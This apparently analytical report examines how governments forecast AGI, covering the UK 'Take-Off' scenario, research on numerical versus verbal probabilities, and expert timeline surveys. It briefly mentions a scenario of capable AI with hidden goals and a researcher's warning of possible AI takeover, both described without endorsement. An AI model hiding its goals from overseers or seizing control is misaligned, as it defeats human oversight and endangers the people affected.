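Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026, and the bottom of their range was out of date almost at once. By February, according to the METR figure in the British document, the best models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. Those tasks are three times as long as the ones in the "stalls" scenario for 2030 and, if a day means eight working hours, three quarters as long as the ones in "slows". On this measure, the British office was right to leave out a scenario in which progress stops, though software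 is only one kind of task and progress in robotics may still stall.

The two documents also define AGI differently. The OECD variant requires AI to match people at all nine abilities, including handling objects and acting as a robot in the natural world. The robots in "Take-Off" fit the description of those in "Progress accelerates", which are one level short of this requirement. The AI in "Take-Off" would therefore not be AGI under the OECD's definition, even though it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The British definition includes even the far weaker AI in "Augmented Growth".

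Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities either, but they reported what their experts expected. The performance levels the experts described for 2030 matched "Progress slows" and "Progress continues". Some also found superintelligence by 2030 plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades. The middle of the range therefore seemed the best guess in 2025, at least to this small group. The British document does not include a comparable account of expert expectations.

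Agreement between the British and OECD scenarios is not independent confirmation. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the outside experts the British office thanked, and parts of the two descriptions of AI in 2030 are nearly identical in wording.

### Whether including "Take-Off" is a judgment of plausibility

The UK government calls its scenarios "plausible and stretching". A stretching scenario can test a plan even if it will never happen. The government asked readers to treat the scenarios partly in this way when it said that using them requires "suspending disbelief". If "Take-Off" were only stretching, and not also plausible, its inclusion would not show what officials believe.

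But the office also claimed that research and expert judgment had ensured that each scenario was plausible. It excluded implausible outcomes by setting the ends of its scales at the most extreme plausible outcomes for 2030. The capability scale starts above AI's 2026 level and has "Take-Off" at the top. By its own rules, then, the office considered it more plausible that AI would outperform experts at virtually everything by 2030 than that it would stop improving.

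This judgment is a surprising one for a government to publish, but it sets no minimum probability. British officials also plan for emergencies that they give less than a 0.2 percent chance of happening. "Take-Off" combines very capable AI with hidden goals, so it is less likely than very capable AI alone. A department could therefore take the capability seriously, doubt that the AI would hide its goals, and still use the scenario as the office intended.

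## Should a foresight report put a number on AGI?

When Britain's health department chose which of the five official scenarios for 2030 to test its policies against, it had no published odds to use or dispute. Official authors have reasons for withholding odds on AGI, some of them good.

### Reasons to leave the number out

Foresight staff write scenarios to stop planners from focusing on one future. If staff gave one scenario a 60 percent chance, many readers would plan for that one and skim the rest.

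This is a good argument against putting numbers on scenarios. A story as detailed as "Take-Off" has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. But the report could put a likelihood on a single claim that several scenarios share, such as AI matching an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which happens in three of the five. Readers would still need all five stories to think through what happens next. *Global Foresight 2036*, published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, includes both kinds of material. It presents percentages from a survey about AGI, Taiwan and nuclear weapons alongside six "snow leopards", little-noticed developments that could turn out to matter a great deal.

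Negele and colleagues point out that AGI also lacks an agreed definition and that some researchers avoid the term altogether. Nor does it have a base rate, meaning a record of how often similar things have happened. There are no earlier arrivals of AGI to count in the way an insurer counts house fires. John Stuart Mill thought probabilities had no real value unless they were based on plenty of reliable data, and John Maynard Keynes wrote "we simply do not know" about such matters.

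Authors can work around the lack of an agreed definition by choosing one and stating it in the report. The missing base rate is a bigger problem. Analysts give odds on one-off events, such as the fall of a particular president, but presidents fall often enough to provide some guidance. AGI has no such close precedents. An intelligence estimate can reflect that by giving a wide range with low confidence. If analysts give no range, planners have to make one up.

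Readers may also mistake a published figure for policy. If a defence ministry wrote that AGI was likely by 2040, newspapers would report that the government expected AGI, companies would cite the forecast to investors, and rival states might speed up their own programmes. This worry is more serious for AGI than for most subjects, because a race to build it could make it more dangerous.

But governments already run this risk when they make forecasts in words. Ursula von der Leyen's remark about human-like reasoning arriving in 2026 was widely repeated, though it gave no probability. Britain publishes the odds of a pandemic, and few readers mistake them for a policy goal. A ministry worried about this could publish a panel's answers without endorsing them, as Japan does with its Delphi dates.

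Intelligence officers most often object that numbers give false precision. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more open to gathering further information, which is roughly the opposite of what the objection predicts. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the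 poorer forecasters. The main risk of putting a number in a foresight report therefore seems to be overconfidence among the people who estimate it, rather than misuse by its readers.

### What vague words cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent. They told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

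*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much information such wording loses. It used data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts, all as percentages, on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

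The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 95 percent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.05², or 0.0025. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal category and scored it again. If the only categories are "likely" and "unlikely", 95 percent becomes 75 percent and the score rises to 0.0625.

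The table shows how much worse the scores became on average. "Superforecasters" are the top 2 percent of performers each year.

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as in "we judge that" | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |
| Three, as in high, moderate and low confidence | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Seven, as in Directive 203 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |

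The superforecasters' percentages look large partly because their scores were close to zero, so a small absolute increase was a large percentage increase. Their median loss was 142 percent with two categories and 1.7 percent with the official seven.

Friedman and colleagues concluded that analysts should add numbers to their words. Their results support this for the best forecasters, but the last row of the table shows that an ordinary forecaster lost less than 1 percent in accuracy by using the seven terms in Directive 203 instead. Nearly all the gain comes from using a defined scale, and very little from replacing "likely" with 63 percent.

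The 2021 edition of *Global Trends* used the word "unclear" for AGI's emergence, which amounts to a single category covering everything from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers didn't test that case, but a person who answered 50 percent to every question would get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happened, about 63 percent worse than the tournament average of 0.153.

Once the researchers allowed for overall forecasting skill, practice, teamwork and a one-hour course in probability predicted who in the tournament could make fine distinctions reliably. Education and skill with numbers did not, which weakens the objection Sherman Kent's "poets" might raise that they have no gift for numbers.

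### The Canadian scorecard

The tournament forecasters were volunteers, but *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that working analysts made in the reports of a Canadian intelligence unit between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached a number to their judgments, from 0 to 10 chances in 10. Experts on each subject then checked what had happened.

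The analysts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of their forecasts. Their probabilities accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. They also avoided probabilities near 50 percent. Their main fault was underconfidence. When they gave an event a 75 percent chance, for instance, a probability closer to 90 percent would have been more accurate. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

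These analysts worked with numerical probabilities for years, and their forecasts were not overconfident. That is evidence against the fear of false precision, but it comes from one unit whose reports were not written for the public, so we can't tell from it how people would react to a published number.

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out some forecasts for reasons that also apply to AGI. For about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts, nobody could say clearly whether the event had happened, usually because the analysts had not defined it precisely enough. About 16 percent of forecasts had no number because they relied on words such as "could" and "might". The 2021 definition of AGI, as a system that "may match or exceed" human understanding, has both faults. Counting the excluded forecasts as partial or even-odds calls worsened the average Brier score from 0.074 to between 0.09 and 0.10,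 which is still good.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used terms such as "likely" that the researchers could translate into numbers. These forecasts were also well calibrated, and again too cautious. So analysts can use words and still have their accuracy measured, provided the words have fixed meanings.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and therefore don't know their biases. The idea of reviewing past estimates is old, though. Marchio (2016), in *How good is your batting average?*, describes early American "post-mortems" that reviewed important estimates, mainly to find gaps in what the agencies had known.

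### From one year to twenty

It is unclear how much of this applies to a report that looks twenty years ahead. The average tournament forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and twenty years is about 96 times as long. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer questions in their data, but they acknowledged that they could not say whether the same held for forecasts over several years.

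The Canadian forecasts were also short-range. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out in *Judging political judgment* that 96 percent of them covered less than a year. More than half earned almost perfect scores, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. For example, it is usually safe to say that two countries won't go to war in the next six months. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts did worst on long-range questions, which often covered five years or more. In the Canadian follow-up, the analysts' key judgments were as accurate as the rest. This partly answers the concern about easy questions, but it can't answer the one about short time ranges.

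The record of *Global Trends* does not settle the matter either. The nearest thing to a systematic review covers a single edition. James Wirtz and Roger George assessed the forecasts in *Global Trends 2025* and identified several biases behind them, according to Political Science Quarterly's *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022). They remarked that scholars and practitioners had spent little time on what makes such forecasts succeed or fail. Other retrospectives are more casual. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) called the 2004 edition eerily prescient in some ways and "totally off in others". The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) doubted that anyone could forecast much better than chance fifteen to twenty years ahead. No one seems to have scored the whole series, which would be hard because so many of its statements have neither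 a date nor a likelihood.

A number communicates what the author believes, and this works the same way at any range. Kennedy would have misread "a fair chance" just as badly if the invasion had been twenty years off. A number should also distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, but the evidence that forecasters can do this extends only to somewhere between one and five years ahead. For a twenty-year forecast, a broad term from the official scale therefore seems defensible, but a bare "63 percent" does not.

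*The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) gives the example of a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large set of his predictions could show which. AGI will arrive at most once, so an agency that publishes a single number for it can never find out whether the number was well judged. If the agency instead publishes fifty dated judgments about technology, some of them due within five years, it can learn a lot about its methods before the AGI judgment falls due.

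The Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but Tetlock and Mellers noted that missing a big event is usually worse than a false alarm. An analyst could have an excellent score and still have failed to foresee a world war. Governments therefore have reason to prepare for AGI even at fairly low odds. This doesn't justify inflating the odds, because analysts who do so take the decision about how much risk to accept away from ministers.

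### Numbers a government could borrow

A ministry that wanted an estimate in 2026 could start with existing forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

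The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms 90 percent of their colleagues. The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did.

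The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it will happen. If it does, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance that it will happen and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2047.

The dates apply only to the 80 percent of cases in which AGI arrives this century. The overall chance of AGI is therefore roughly 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40 percent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although the institute's heading could be read as giving a 50 percent chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. An American analyst who adopted the experts' view would have to call AGI "unlikely" by 2050.

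Respondents to the Atlantic Council's survey sounded much more confident. In November and December 2025, the Council questioned 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries, about half of them American and roughly three quarters over 50. Of these, 58 percent expected AGI by 2036, which the survey defined as AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task".

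That 58 percent is a share of respondents, not a probability. If each of them gave AGI a 55 percent chance and the rest gave it 10 percent, the average estimate would be about 36 percent. The respondents were also specialists in world affairs, not AI. The Atlantic Council published a dissent from one of its technology directors, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who said it was unclear whether training on more data with more computing power would ever produce true reasoning.

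These two surveys differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the wording. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers offers a cleaner comparison because it randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of the question. One version asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked when machines could do so for every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

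| Question | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale beats top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | experts, 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The same | superforecasters, 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI matches or exceeds people "across any task" | geostrategists, 2025 | 58% of them expect it by 2036 |
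| Machines beat people at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Machines beat people at every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by 2116 |

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that other writers had reported the answers about tasks far more widely than those about occupations. A ministry that quotes only 2047, the answer for tasks, or only 2116, the answer for occupations, is in effect choosing its forecast when it chooses which question to cite. AI Impacts proposes combining the two, which avoids cherry-picking but doesn't resolve the contradiction between them.

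Even the careful panel has trouble with wording. A footnote to the 2026 results describes AGI as a system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. This is stricter than the main definition because AI must beat the best person rather than the top tenth, but looser because "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations. It also drops the limit on cost. Asking what panellists will agree on has caused confusion before. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the project, objected to how it presented forecasts of the panel's future opinion, and the institute revised both the post and the report.

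The panel has also tended to underestimate short-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that models had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations on technical benchmarks. In the 2026 survey, panellists estimated the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The expert median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that could already handle tasks nearly that long, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A government using the panel's dates might reasonably move them earlier, though underestimating progress over months doesn't prove that a forecast for 2050 is also too conservative.

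### The forecasts that moved in November 2026

By the autumn, some prominent forecasters had changed their forecasts substantially. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, published in Defense One on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI had begun to speed up research, which might create a runaway loop.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up published the day before, described how people were revising their forecasts after a new report from METR. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also issued an update. Mowshowitz noted that there were also many sceptics.

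These statements are evidence, since the people making them follow the field closely and several had previously expected slower progress. But "as soon as" and "possible" describe the early end of a forecast rather than its middle. People who change their minds also get more attention than people who don't. The broad panel's views have changed more slowly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 74 percent of its members changed their forecast of AI's impact by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. That was before the METR report, so the panel's median of 2050 may be out of date.

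Forecasts can also reverse direction. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), three researchers connected with the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier again in 2026. A foresight report published every four or five years would have missed both changes. This is perhaps the best practical argument against printing a number in such a report. The remedy is to revise the number every year, between editions, and to say in advance what would change it.

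### Turning "unclear" into an estimate

Suppose an American analyst in late 2026 has to replace the 2021 label, "AGI emergence and capability are unclear", with a judgment that meets Directive 203. The test, its thresholds and all the figures in this example are invented.

The analyst first replaces AGI with something people can check. An independent body collects 1,000 work assignments from 50 occupations done mainly at a computer and keeps the assignments secret. Employers in each field grade the results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them. An AI system passes if employers accept at least 90 percent of its work and it costs no more than an experienced professional. The analyst sets the deadline at 31 December 2040.

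The analyst then estimates the probability. She thinks most of the disagreement is about whether today's methods, refined and given more computing power, are enough, and she puts the chance that they are at 50 percent. If they are, she gives AI a 90 percent chance of passing by the deadline, and if they aren't, 40 percent, since researchers would have fourteen years to find something better. The total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 65 percent, which is "likely".

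A colleague who puts the chance that today's methods suffice at 30 percent gets 55 percent overall, and one who puts it at 70 percent gets 75 percent. All three can agree on the same sentence, because "likely" covers 55 to 80 percent. The breadth of the official terms is helpful here, though it looks like a weakness in a forecast of next month's election.

The analyst then rates her confidence as low, in a separate sentence as the directive requires. She also states her main assumption and the signs that would change her mind, and notes how the judgment differs from the previous one. The finished text might read:

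> An AI system will likely (55–80 percent) pass the work test by 31 December 2040. We have low confidence in this judgment, which relies on expert opinion and on trends only a few years old. We assume that no war or treaty interrupts the supply of advanced chips for more than two years. If a system reaches a pass rate of 60 percent before 2030, we will raise our estimate to "very likely". If the best pass rate rises by less than five percentage points in two years while investment keeps growing, we will lower the estimate to "roughly even chance". In 2021 we called the emergence of AGI unclear.

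The promised revisions are calculated the same way. Slow progress would lower the analyst's belief in today's methods to 20 percent, for an overall estimate of 50 percent. Fast progress would raise that belief to 90 percent, for an overall estimate of 85 percent.

At least three people should check the text against Directive 203 before publication. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters judged 64 analytical reports using criteria based on the directive. Individual raters were unreliable even after training, but the combined ratings of a group had good to excellent reliability.

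Defining AGI is the hardest step. Analysts have little evidence for choosing a probability, but they can correct it every year as more comes in. By contrast, they have to fix the test for AGI before they know what AI or office work will look like in 2040, and if they keep changing it, nobody can compare one year's estimate with the next. Developers may also train their systems to do well on the kind of assignments in the test, so a system could pass and still be unable to do a job. The definition also affects the estimate more than who makes the forecast. Experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in 2026 differed by three years, whereas AI researchers who answered two versions of what should have been nearly the same question differed by 69 years.
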